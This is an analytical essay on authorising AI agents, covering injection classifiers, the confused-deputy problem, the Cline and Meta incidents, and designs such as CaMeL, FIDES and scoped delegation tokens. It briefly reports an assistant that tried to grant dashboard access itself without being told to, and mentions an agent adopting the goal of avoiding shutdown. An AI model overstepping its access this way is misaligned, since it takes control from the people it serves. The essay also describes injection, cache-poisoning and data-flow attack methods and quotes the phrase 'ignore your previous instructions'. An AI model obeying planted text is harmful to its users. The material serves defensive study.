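The company could instead ask the manager each time. The bound does not apply to her answer, because she knows what she requested and the rule lacks that information. But her attention is limited, and if she had to answer 1,000 questions to catch 20 mistakes, she would probably start clicking "yes" out of habit. Context can reduce the number of questions. Suppose her original message had named the folder in 900 of the 980 wanted deletions and in none of the unwanted ones. The company could then ask about only the 100 deletions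 where she had named no folder, 20 of which would be unwanted. A rule that only minimised errors would still allow all 100, because 80 of them are wanted, so the gain comes from being able to ask her. Siu and colleagues make a related point in response to the objection that tracking context is impractical. They say operators can use rough approximations, and can flag an agent that widens its own task instead of blocking it.

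### What content can still show

The bound is high only for actions whose good and bad versions are both common. When a system handles many kinds of action, the lowest possible error is an average over them:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\min(p_a,\ 1-p_a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of all actions that are of kind $a$, and $p_a$ is the share of that kind that are unauthorised. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 deletions, there are 100 attempts to forward a security code to an outside address, of which 90 are unauthorised. A system that allowed everything would make 110 errors, while one that allowed the deletions and blocked the forwarding would make 30. Judging actions by content alone therefore removes most of the errors, so Siu and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that content carries no useful information. Their argument is strongest against treating content as sufficient.

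An attacker can respond by choosing actions that look ordinary, such as deletions, because a content rule that allows normal work will allow them too. The rule still stops careless attackers and some accidents, but the remaining unauthorised actions are increasingly ones it cannot distinguish from authorised ones.

For a few actions, $p$ is 1 and content does settle whether the action was authorised. Siu and colleagues accept this, treating some objectives, such as weaponising a pathogen, as outside an agent's permitted scope in any context. A company can add actions to this category by policy. If it forbids its agents to decrypt browser passwords, $p$ is 1 for that action too, until it grants an exception. A ban on deleting files would be equally easy to enforce, but most companies could not work under it.

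### Prompt-injection classifiers

The most common content-based defence for agents is a small model that scores how much each tool output resembles an injection before the agent reads it. The model assesses the text an agent reads, not the action the agent takes, so the 45-task review doesn't directly show that this defence must fail. A planted passage may request an ordinary deletion and still be recognisable from its wording. In the benchmarks it often is, because it contains phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions".

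Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of these detectors on the outputs that agents' tools return. He replayed AgentDojo's correct tool calls for 97 tasks without running a model and collected 339 outputs that he knew to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. He did much the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

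False alarm rates on harmless outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs at its default setting. Because a task involves several outputs and one alarm can stop it, these alarms would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message consisting only of "Password updated."

To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless outputs. The results varied widely across benchmarks.

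| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

BIPIA is an older benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code answers. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which explains its score there. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the three benchmarks, but it did include text in the style of tool outputs. Horizon-Labs also raised almost no false alarms on the two agent benchmarks at its default setting, so a detector can perform well and raise few false alarms when attacks resemble its training material.

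These figures are upper bounds, as Liu says, because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the detector could reword them. Every detector except PIGuard also missed most BIPIA attacks that asked for a harmless, unrelated task, and the best of these detectors caught 39%. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, a task with 100 harmless outputs would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if alarms were independent.

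Developers' own test results tend to look better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that when classifiers have false alarm rates below 1% on their own test sets, it is because the test data matches the training data. That paper comes from the developers of a competing detector, but Shire and Kim (2026) report a similar gap in *PIDS-Bench*. On data like its training data, one of their detectors scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught. It still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts they drew from public collections on security-related topics. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate false alarms in daily use. Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem for any of the detectors they trained.

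A larger model can instead act as a judge, and it can also be given the user's request. Liu tried this with two general-purpose models, which caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks at the same 1% setting, a respectable result but worse than that of the best small detectors. The wording of the judge's instructions greatly affects the results. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one wording caught 11% of indirect injections with a 1.4% false-alarm rate, and another caught 93% with an 18.9% false-alarm rate. The second also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

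A colleague entitled to recommend deleting the archive might have written the line on the shared drive that did so. A detector strict enough to flag that line would also flag much ordinary office writing, and the line alone does not show whether its author had any authority over the archive. When the agent picks the folder by itself, there is no planted text for a detector to find.

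## Whose authority an action uses: the confused deputy

When an agent obeys a line planted on the shared drive, whoever wrote the line can use the manager's login through the agent. This kind of failure is older than language models and is called the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a program that destroyed a company's billing records.

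### The compiler and the billing file

The company was Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a file called STAT, in the system directory SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

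The billing file, BILL, was in SYSX too. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every permission check passed. The customer had permission to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler had permission to write to SYSX. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system never checked his rights to it because the request came from the compiler.

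Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, since customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some people have legitimate access to that directory. A ban on the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

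Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. It was supposed to use its licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, so a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other mechanisms for things that weren't files.

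### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which a program uses just by running under a certain account or licence, without selecting it for a particular request. According to the forum thread *Confused Deputy*, the attack requires both that the file's name does not carry the authority to open it and that the system silently uses the program's own permission instead.

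A capability combines an object's name with the authority to use it. It is a reference to one object that a program cannot forge, and holding it entitles the program to use that object. When a customer asks a porter with a master key to open locker 12, the porter has to know whose locker it is. If customers must instead hand over the locker's own key, they can have a locker opened only if they hold its key. Habitat Chronicles (2017) tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) defended it against common misconceptions.

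In Hardy's capability version of the story, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and each customer supplies one for the output file. A customer who can't write to BILL can't supply a capability for it, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden names. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than those based on access lists. He worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS was a capability system, so he had an interest in that conclusion.

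An agent that runs under the manager's login has ambient authority over everything she can open, change or delete. With capabilities, she could give it access to only the folders that needed tidying. As with least privilege, this would not protect the archive if it were one of those folders. The line can name the archive without carrying any authority over it, and the model, like the compiler, cannot reliably keep the manager's authority separate from someone else's request.

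### Source authorisation

Siu and colleagues call indirect prompt injection the confused deputy in agent form, and describe the condition it breaks as source authorisation: an instruction must come from someone entitled to give it. A web page that claims to speak for an administrator does not meet the condition, since the agent cannot verify the claim. In Siu and colleagues' formal notation, let $X$ be the inputs whose instructions led to an action, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the sources of input $x$, and $S_{\text{auth}}$ the sources that the system has authenticated. The basic condition is

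$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in \mathcal{L}(x):\quad s \in S_{\text{auth}}$$

Every instruction the agent follows must come only from authenticated sources. This requirement is difficult to apply because the same source can be legitimate for one purpose and not for another. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent has permission to read an email inbox, but strangers can put text in it. The agent should use an email as information without taking orders from its author.

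Authenticating a user also doesn't establish what he is entitled to. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. He is logged in and makes the request openly, but the agent has access to the personnel database and he does not. This is closer to Hardy's story than the planted line is, because the customer at Tymshare was also a legitimate user who asked for something beyond his rights. A check on the source of a request therefore has to cover what the person may ask for as well as who he is. Two incidents in 2026 show the difference between identity and entitlement.

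### Cline: a stranger's bug report

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude by posting a report. The report's title went directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

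Cline had limited the agent's permissions so that it could read the code and comment on bug reports but not change the code. However, the agent's job shared a cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse) with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. Someone who got the agent to run a command could plant altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials. The nightly job used no language model, but it would also be a confused deputy, because it would run a stranger's files with its own authority to publish.

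The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Khan's *Clinejection* lists four further attempts to reach Cline before he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install Cline's command-line version, so the exposed token still worked. On 17 February an unknown party used it to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

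Rizwan reports that the rest of the program was unchanged and that nobody accessed user data. The intruder could have done far more harm with the same token. Cline used one npm package for its nightly and production versions, so a credential taken from the nightly job could publish to all users.

The evidence that the token leaked through the agent is good but indirect. Khan found failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of his published cache-poisoning tool, though he couldn't establish how the intruder got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to a bug report with an injection in its title. If that is right, Cline had authorised the person who filed the report to report a bug, and the agent treated the report as authority to run commands.

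### Meta: someone else's account

The attackers in the Meta case made their requests directly to an AI-assisted support tool that helps people who are locked out of Instagram, so they didn't need to hide an instruction in a document. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, many of them asked the chatbot to link their own email address to the account they wanted.

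Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system sent password reset links to strangers because it did not check whether the address a person gave matched the one on the account. The strangers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta's letter calls its Nebraska count an upper limit because some people who used the links may have owned the accounts. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher total. The two totals may count different things, since Meta's Nebraska figure leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication.

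Meta says the support tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate code path. The distinction affects which team should fix the problem, but in either case the system could reset other people's passwords and did not verify that the requester owned the account. A better injection detector would not have helped, because a locked-out owner would also ask for a reset link. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to compare the addresses before relaunching it. Ordinary code can make that comparison without a language model.

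### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Cline could remove its triage agent, but many useful agents have to read strangers' text and act for their principal in the same task. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes these as a planning model that never sees what the tools return and a quarantined model that reads untrusted material but makes no decisions.

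In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. With CaMeL, the planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes a plan to read the file, extract the payment details and make the payment. The software around the models runs the plan and stores the file's contents in a variable, which the planner can refer to but not read. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the contents and returns the account number and amount. Before making the payment, the software can check the source of those values against a security policy.

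If the bill contains an instruction to delete an archive, the agent won't follow it, because the model that reads the bill cannot add a step to the plan. But an attacker can still change the account number, and the agent will then make one payment, as the user asked, to the wrong person. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this an attack on the data flow rather than the control flow, which determines the agent's steps.

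Later tests show that CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo to test attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% when CaMeL only separated the two models, partly because some attacks caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong value. Adding explicit policies on where data could go reduced the rate only to 23.1%. No attack succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines whether a later step runs. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

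*AutoDojo* (2026) reports more encouraging results for attacks that plant instructions. CaMeL kept their success rate below 7% on several newer models, for both AgentDojo's original attacks and newly generated ones, but the share of ordinary tasks completed varied widely between models. Scores for useful work during an attack need careful interpretation, because the benchmark sometimes makes the task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the attack on the bill task overwrites the payment details, so even a perfectly secure agent could not pay the bill.

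### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a design called FIDES, in which every piece of data carries a label. An integrity label marks it as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

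$$T \sqcup U = U$$

$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

The first line means that mixing trusted and untrusted text produces untrusted text. The second means that if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user wants an agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool. The emails are untrusted because anyone can send her one, so FIDES stores their text in a variable, outside the planner's prompt. The planner uses an isolated model to summarise the text, and the summary goes into a second variable, also untrusted. The planner then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The policy requires the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted, but allows untrusted text in the message. A malicious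 email could still cause the isolated model to write an empty summary, but it could not change who receives the message.

The planner can also read a variable's contents, but its prompt then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action that requires trust. FIDES assumes that anything in the prompt may have influenced the next action and doesn't try to find out which text led the model to a command. This is safe but blocks some legitimate work.

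Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES without them allowed 21. With checks, neither allowed any, once the researchers had excluded cases that they thought AgentDojo had misjudged. FIDES's advantage was in the amount of ordinary work it could still complete when nobody was attacking:

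| Tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of its tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Both still completed far fewer banking and Slack tasks than the unprotected agent.

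Another reason for the perfect security result is that Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let the attacker's instructions through.

### "Do what this email asks"

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the prompt untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. The same thing happens if she tells the agent to "do what this email asks", even though her request gives the email's author some authority over her account that he would otherwise lack.

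In their formal framework, Siu and colleagues make an exception for such cases. A recipe website may tell a cooking agent to bake at 350°F, because the user asked for the recipe and baking serves that task. Let $A$ mean that the action serves the user's task, and $S$ that all the instructions behind it came from authenticated sources. Their definition of a secure action then includes

$$A \land (S \lor A)$$

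which is logically equivalent to $A$ alone. With the exception written this way, the source check can never change the verdict. That contradicts another of their examples, in which the website also tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation even though paying serves the task, but the formula would allow it. The example seems right and the formula too generous, because a user who asks for a recipe hasn't let its author choose her card.

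*AgentTracer* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. If the user tells an agent to follow one file, and that file refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may read the spreadsheet as data but may not take new tasks from it. This stops the user's authority from passing from one document to the next, but the file the user named could still contain instructions the user would refuse.

FIDES can instead have the isolated model read the email and return only one of a few fixed options, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the message or sending an out-of-office reply. The email's author can influence which option the agent picks, and often details such as the time of the meeting, but cannot add a bank transfer to the list. This works well for routine requests but helps less when the user wants the agent to handle something that nobody listed in advance.

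### Back to the shared drive

If the agent deletes the archive because of a planted line, the action clearly fails the source authorisation check. The manager's login was valid, but the line's author was not entitled to order the deletion. With FIDES, the company could label file sizes and dates as trusted, since the file server generates them, and label documents that any employee can edit as untrusted. If the planner read the planted line, the policy would block the deletion.

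Integrity labels can also list everyone who could have written a document. If only the archive's owner could edit the file that recommends deletion, the company might reasonably trust it, but if the whole office could, the label would not show who wrote the line.

The check finds nothing wrong when the agent chooses the archive because it is large and old. The request came from the manager and the sizes came from the file server. In their formal framework, Siu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a cooking agent sent to buy ingredients adds a new pan to the basket. They treat this fault as separate from source authorisation because no outside source commanded the purchase. In a later position paper, however, they say that an agent violates source authorisation when it sets itself a new goal, such as avoiding shutdown, because nobody can grant it that authority. This would be hard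 to extend to the archive, because the manager left the agent to decide how to free the space. If every step it worked out for itself counted as an unauthorised instruction, it couldn't tidy anything.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make harmful mistakes even when all the data is trusted. In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. The labels permitted this because the amount was trusted data. They would permit deleting the archive for the same reason.

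## Delegated authority: how it is granted, narrowed and recorded

Checking the source of an instruction can confirm that it came from the office manager and that she was entitled to give it, but not how much of her authority she passed to the agent. She may be able to delete anything on the shared drive and decide which colleagues can open it, but she only wanted more free space. People delegated limited authority to one another long before computers existed, and the law has detailed rules for when someone exceeds the authority they were given.

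### What agency law offers

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that judges often cite, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally in the principal's interest.

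An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to take the action, based on what she has said or done towards him. A shop owner who tells her assistant to order more paper has authorised an order from the usual supplier, even if she didn't name one. Apparent authority depends on whether an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised, and the belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to stop ordering but doesn't tell the supplier, which has filled his orders for years. If he places another order, he disobeys her, but she may still have to pay for it.

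A valid credential gives a service a reason to accept a request, but it doesn't show that the principal wanted the request made.

The commentary to the Restatement says that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, expressed a similar view in September 2026, when he said he would resist treating AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa notes that no rule or court decision backs that remark yet.

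The agent's duties are the part of agency law that fits software worst. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue or dismiss an agent who breaches these duties, but an AI agent has no job or money to lose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a company can build some of the restraints on its employees into software, for instance by requiring a second approval, but sees no straightforward equivalent for an employee's own judgement that a permitted action would be wrong on this occasion.

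The rules about the grant itself carry over better. A principal can attach conditions to a grant and withdraw it, and she generally can't authorise someone to do what she has no right to do herself. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means transferring the performance of a duty, but it uses delegation in much the same way, with terms such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent work inside the company network.

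Under the Restatement, a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility, so a chain of AI agents needs a record that leads back to a person or a company.

### A token that names both parties

OAuth is the usual way for a person to let a program use her account at a service without sharing her password with the program. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the program presents with each request, and the token's scopes limit what the program can do. A scope is often a broad label such as `dashboards.read`. Two extensions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, allow more detail. Token exchange (RFC 8693, 2020) lets a program trade one token for another that names both the person represented and the party acting for her. Rich authorization requests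 (RFC 9396, 2023) let a program request a particular action on a particular resource.

Suppose an analyst called Dana asks her company's AI assistant about a dashboard that shows how much a customer, Acme, uses the product. The assistant passes the job to a second agent that reads charts. A simplified version of the second agent's token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "chart-agent",
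    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "dashboard",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "acme-usage"
  }],
  "iat": 1780300800,
  "exp": 1780304400
}
```

The top `sub` field names Dana, whom both agents represent. The outer `act` field names the chart agent, which is making the request, and the inner one names the assistant that called the chart agent. The last two numbers are the start and end of an hour, in seconds since 1970. A real token would also name its issuer and the service it is for, and would normally carry the issuer's signature. If the server left out `act`, the dashboard service could not distinguish the agent's request from Dana's, as happens when an agent runs under the office manager's login.

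Recording the chain of delegation does not reduce the authority passed along it. Under RFC 8693, the receiving service must decide on access from the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The authorisation server can give the chart agent less authority than the assistant had, but Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that token exchange does not itself compute a smaller scope at each step.

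Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, prefer two newer formats, ZCAP and UCAN, in which each party signs the authority it passes on and cannot pass on more than it has. They say that in token exchange only the authorisation server can see the chain, and that nothing protects the chain from tampering. This criticism seems too harsh for a signed token like Dana's, because the dashboard service could read the chain and detect any later change. But the service would have to trust the authorisation server's claim that the assistant had delegated the job. With the newer formats, it could check the assistant's own signature.

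### Where the permissions overlap

When an agent acts for a user on a task, it should be able to do only what the user, the agent's own role and the task all allow:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_{\text{user}} \cap A_{\text{agent}} \cap A_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose Dana may edit 40 of her company's 500 dashboards, which includes permission to read them. The assistant may read all 500 but edit none. Dana gives it a one-hour task that covers only the Acme dashboard, one of her 40. Both may read Dana's 40 dashboards, and the task narrows the assistant's access to reading the Acme dashboard for that hour.

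If she asked about a dashboard that the assistant can read but she can't open, their permissions for it would not overlap. The rule therefore stops the employee in Siu and colleagues' example from using an agent to see everyone's salary. If she asked the assistant to correct a label on the Acme dashboard, it would have to refuse, although she could do it herself.

A sub-agent's authority must in turn be a subset of its parent's:

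$$A_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq A_{\text{parent}}$$

If the assistant calls the chart agent after 45 minutes, it can pass on at most the remaining 15 minutes of reading.

The overlap can also be too small for the agent to do its job. In Hardy's story, limiting the compiler to the overlap would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the customer had no right to write to it. But the customer had no right to write to the statistics file either, so the compiler could not have collected statistics. Bucci and colleagues allow for such cases by letting an agent combine what a user delegated with permissions of its own and pass both to a sub-agent, provided it passes nothing that it lacks. The sub-agent's authority is still a subset of its parent's, but it may exceed what the user granted. Hardy's original problem then returns, because the sub-agent has to keep the two authorities apart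 and use each for its own purpose.

Ibrahim and Li express the overlap as a query on a graph of who has delegated what to whom. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department's area, which contains a folder that Bob may view. The agent can view the folder until the hour ends or someone removes its session from the area. The graph can change while the agent is working, whereas a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it.

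A query like this also needs to identify the user behind the request. Ibrahim and Li's printed rule for a folder requires that the agent have a session in the right area and that someone who can view the folder has delegated to it. Suppose one agent serves both Bob and Carol, and only Carol may view a certain folder. While the agent works for Bob, Carol's delegation could still satisfy the rule, and Bob would see the folder. The company could prevent this by giving each user a separate agent identity or by adding the user to the query.

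### A record of one request

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* begins with a test of an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Without being told to, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

The article then illustrates a safer design with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she has allowed, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts a match only once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, it receives the original tracking number instead of creating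 a duplicate request. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

The record is only as reliable as the proof that Emily confirmed it. If the agent can click its own approval button, the record isn't evidence of what she wanted. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation step the agent can't perform, such as tapping a passkey.

Once the dashboard's approver agrees, a separate service grants the access, using a credential the agent never sees. The service takes the details from the record, not from anything the agent writes. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has since moved to another customer's account, the process stops for review. This process is practical for a company that handles many similar requests, but it would be too elaborate for an agent that tidies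 folders.

### Five ways in which delegation fails

Bucci and colleagues' paper is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity standards. It covers failures that can happen even when every component works as designed, and groups them by whether someone failed to bound, attest, enforce, authenticate or interpret the authority.

Authority is poorly bounded when it is broader than the job needs or never expires. Permissions accumulate if nobody removes them after a project finishes. An agent can also combine two harmless grants to do something that neither principal intended. Bucci and colleagues consider banning agents from delegating further a poor remedy, because an agent that can't pass on a small part of its authority will tend to share its whole credential.

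Attestation means keeping a record that others can verify. The paper describes a system that signed the authorisation and the request separately, which an attacker exploited by attaching a different request to a valid authorisation. The developers fixed this by using a single signature to cover both. Many systems store the two records separately with nothing to connect them, so an investigator may be unable to prove which grant an action relied on.

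Enforcement often happens at the wrong time. Dana's token stays valid for the full hour, even if her manager takes her off the Acme account after 20 minutes. The paper uses "ghost execution" for an agent that continues under valid credentials after its purpose has ended. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, Bucci and colleagues want services to check authority at each action. A service that can't complete the check should refuse the action, with some exceptions, such as emergencies. They concede that a request and a withdrawal of authority can still cross in transit.

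Authentication fails when someone steals an agent's credential. Even when it correctly identifies the agent, it does not show that the agent is still authorised to act.

Interpretation fails when an agent carries out a valid instruction in a way the principal didn't mean, and a chain of agents adds opportunities for this. Dana might ask for Acme's usage without its trial accounts, and the assistant might ask the chart agent for total usage. The chart agent would stay within its permissions and return the wrong number. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that such mismatches will spread quickly if each agent complies with anything that doesn't break a fixed rule. It recommends that agents question a request or ask a person when the context makes the request ambiguous.

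Bucci and colleagues also want the system to check whether the principal still has the capacity to delegate authority. They define five states, from normal to permanently incapacitated. If a user seemed impaired, the agent would keep to what she had approved in advance and would not treat her new instructions as authoritative. If she became unresponsive, authority would pass to someone she had named. The durable power of attorney, a comparable legal instrument, remains valid after the principal loses capacity.

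The change is hard to detect. The paper suggests signals such as responsiveness and departures from a person's usual behaviour, but does not settle who would have the authority to decide. If the system wrongly judged a tired user to be impaired, she would lose control of her own agent, perhaps just as she was trying to stop it.

### Bounded Agents

Muruaga's design puts many of these requirements into a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway keeps a signed record of the session, and the model can't change it. A scope has four parts:

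$$S = (R,\ A,\ D,\ X)$$

$R$ is the set of permitted resources, $A$ the permitted types of action, $D$ the permitted classes of data, and $X$ the combinations of actions that the policy forbids. When authority passes to the next agent in the chain, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the new agent's role:

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

The $\sqcap$ operation keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition from either. A sub-agent therefore can't gain permissions or lose prohibitions. Whoever starts the session also declares the task, which can restrict the agent further but can't grant it new permissions.

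Each session also has budgets, such as a limit on irreversible actions. A sub-agent inherits the record of what its parent has already used, so an agent that has made one of its two permitted bank transfers can't create a sub-agent with a fresh allowance of two. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one step of a chain to the next. The proof covers one chain at a time, so it doesn't by itself limit what several sub-agents of the same parent could do together.

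The forbidden combinations address a problem that ordinary permissions miss. An assistant may need both to read confidential dashboards and to email customers, but if it does both in one session, it could leak the data. With that pair in $X$, the gateway refuses outside email for the rest of the session once the agent has read something. Muruaga also allows for longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy.

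To test the gateway without depending on whether a model falls for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. The gateway reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from 75–100% to zero, that of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated records or calendars from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. In separate runs with a live model, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

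The perfect score against data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing from the list.

Muruaga acknowledges that the model does not judge whether a permitted action is the right one. The gateway checks types of action and not their details, so it could allow a payment to the wrong person. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only a single action within the agent's scope. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, since the gateway does not track combinations of actions across sessions. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks.

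As with least privilege, the gateway would let the agent delete the archive if the manager's declared task allowed deletions anywhere on the shared drive. She could have listed only the temporary folders, but she asked the agent for help partly because she didn't know which folders were taking up the space.

### Authority that changes during a run

In Muruaga's model, authority can only narrow during a session. Shajari's proposal also lets it widen again, up to a ceiling that the principal has set:

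$$A_{\text{effective}}(t) \preceq A_{\text{ceiling}}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". At any time $t$, the agent's authority beneath the ceiling depends on current evidence that it can be trusted with the job. In Shajari's example, an owner has tested a trading agent in ordinary markets. In a severe disruption, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, although the agent has not changed. The system might reduce the agent's position limits, require a person's approval or allow it only to make recommendations. New evidence could later restore some of its authority.

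An agent's authority can change while an order is waiting to be sent. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. Before the order goes out, the trading limit falls and the version number rises to 42. A program that treats queued orders as approved would still send it. In Shajari's design, the last checkpoint before the broker compares the version numbers and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval. The same check could also stop a deletion that an agent had scheduled before its principal changed her mind.

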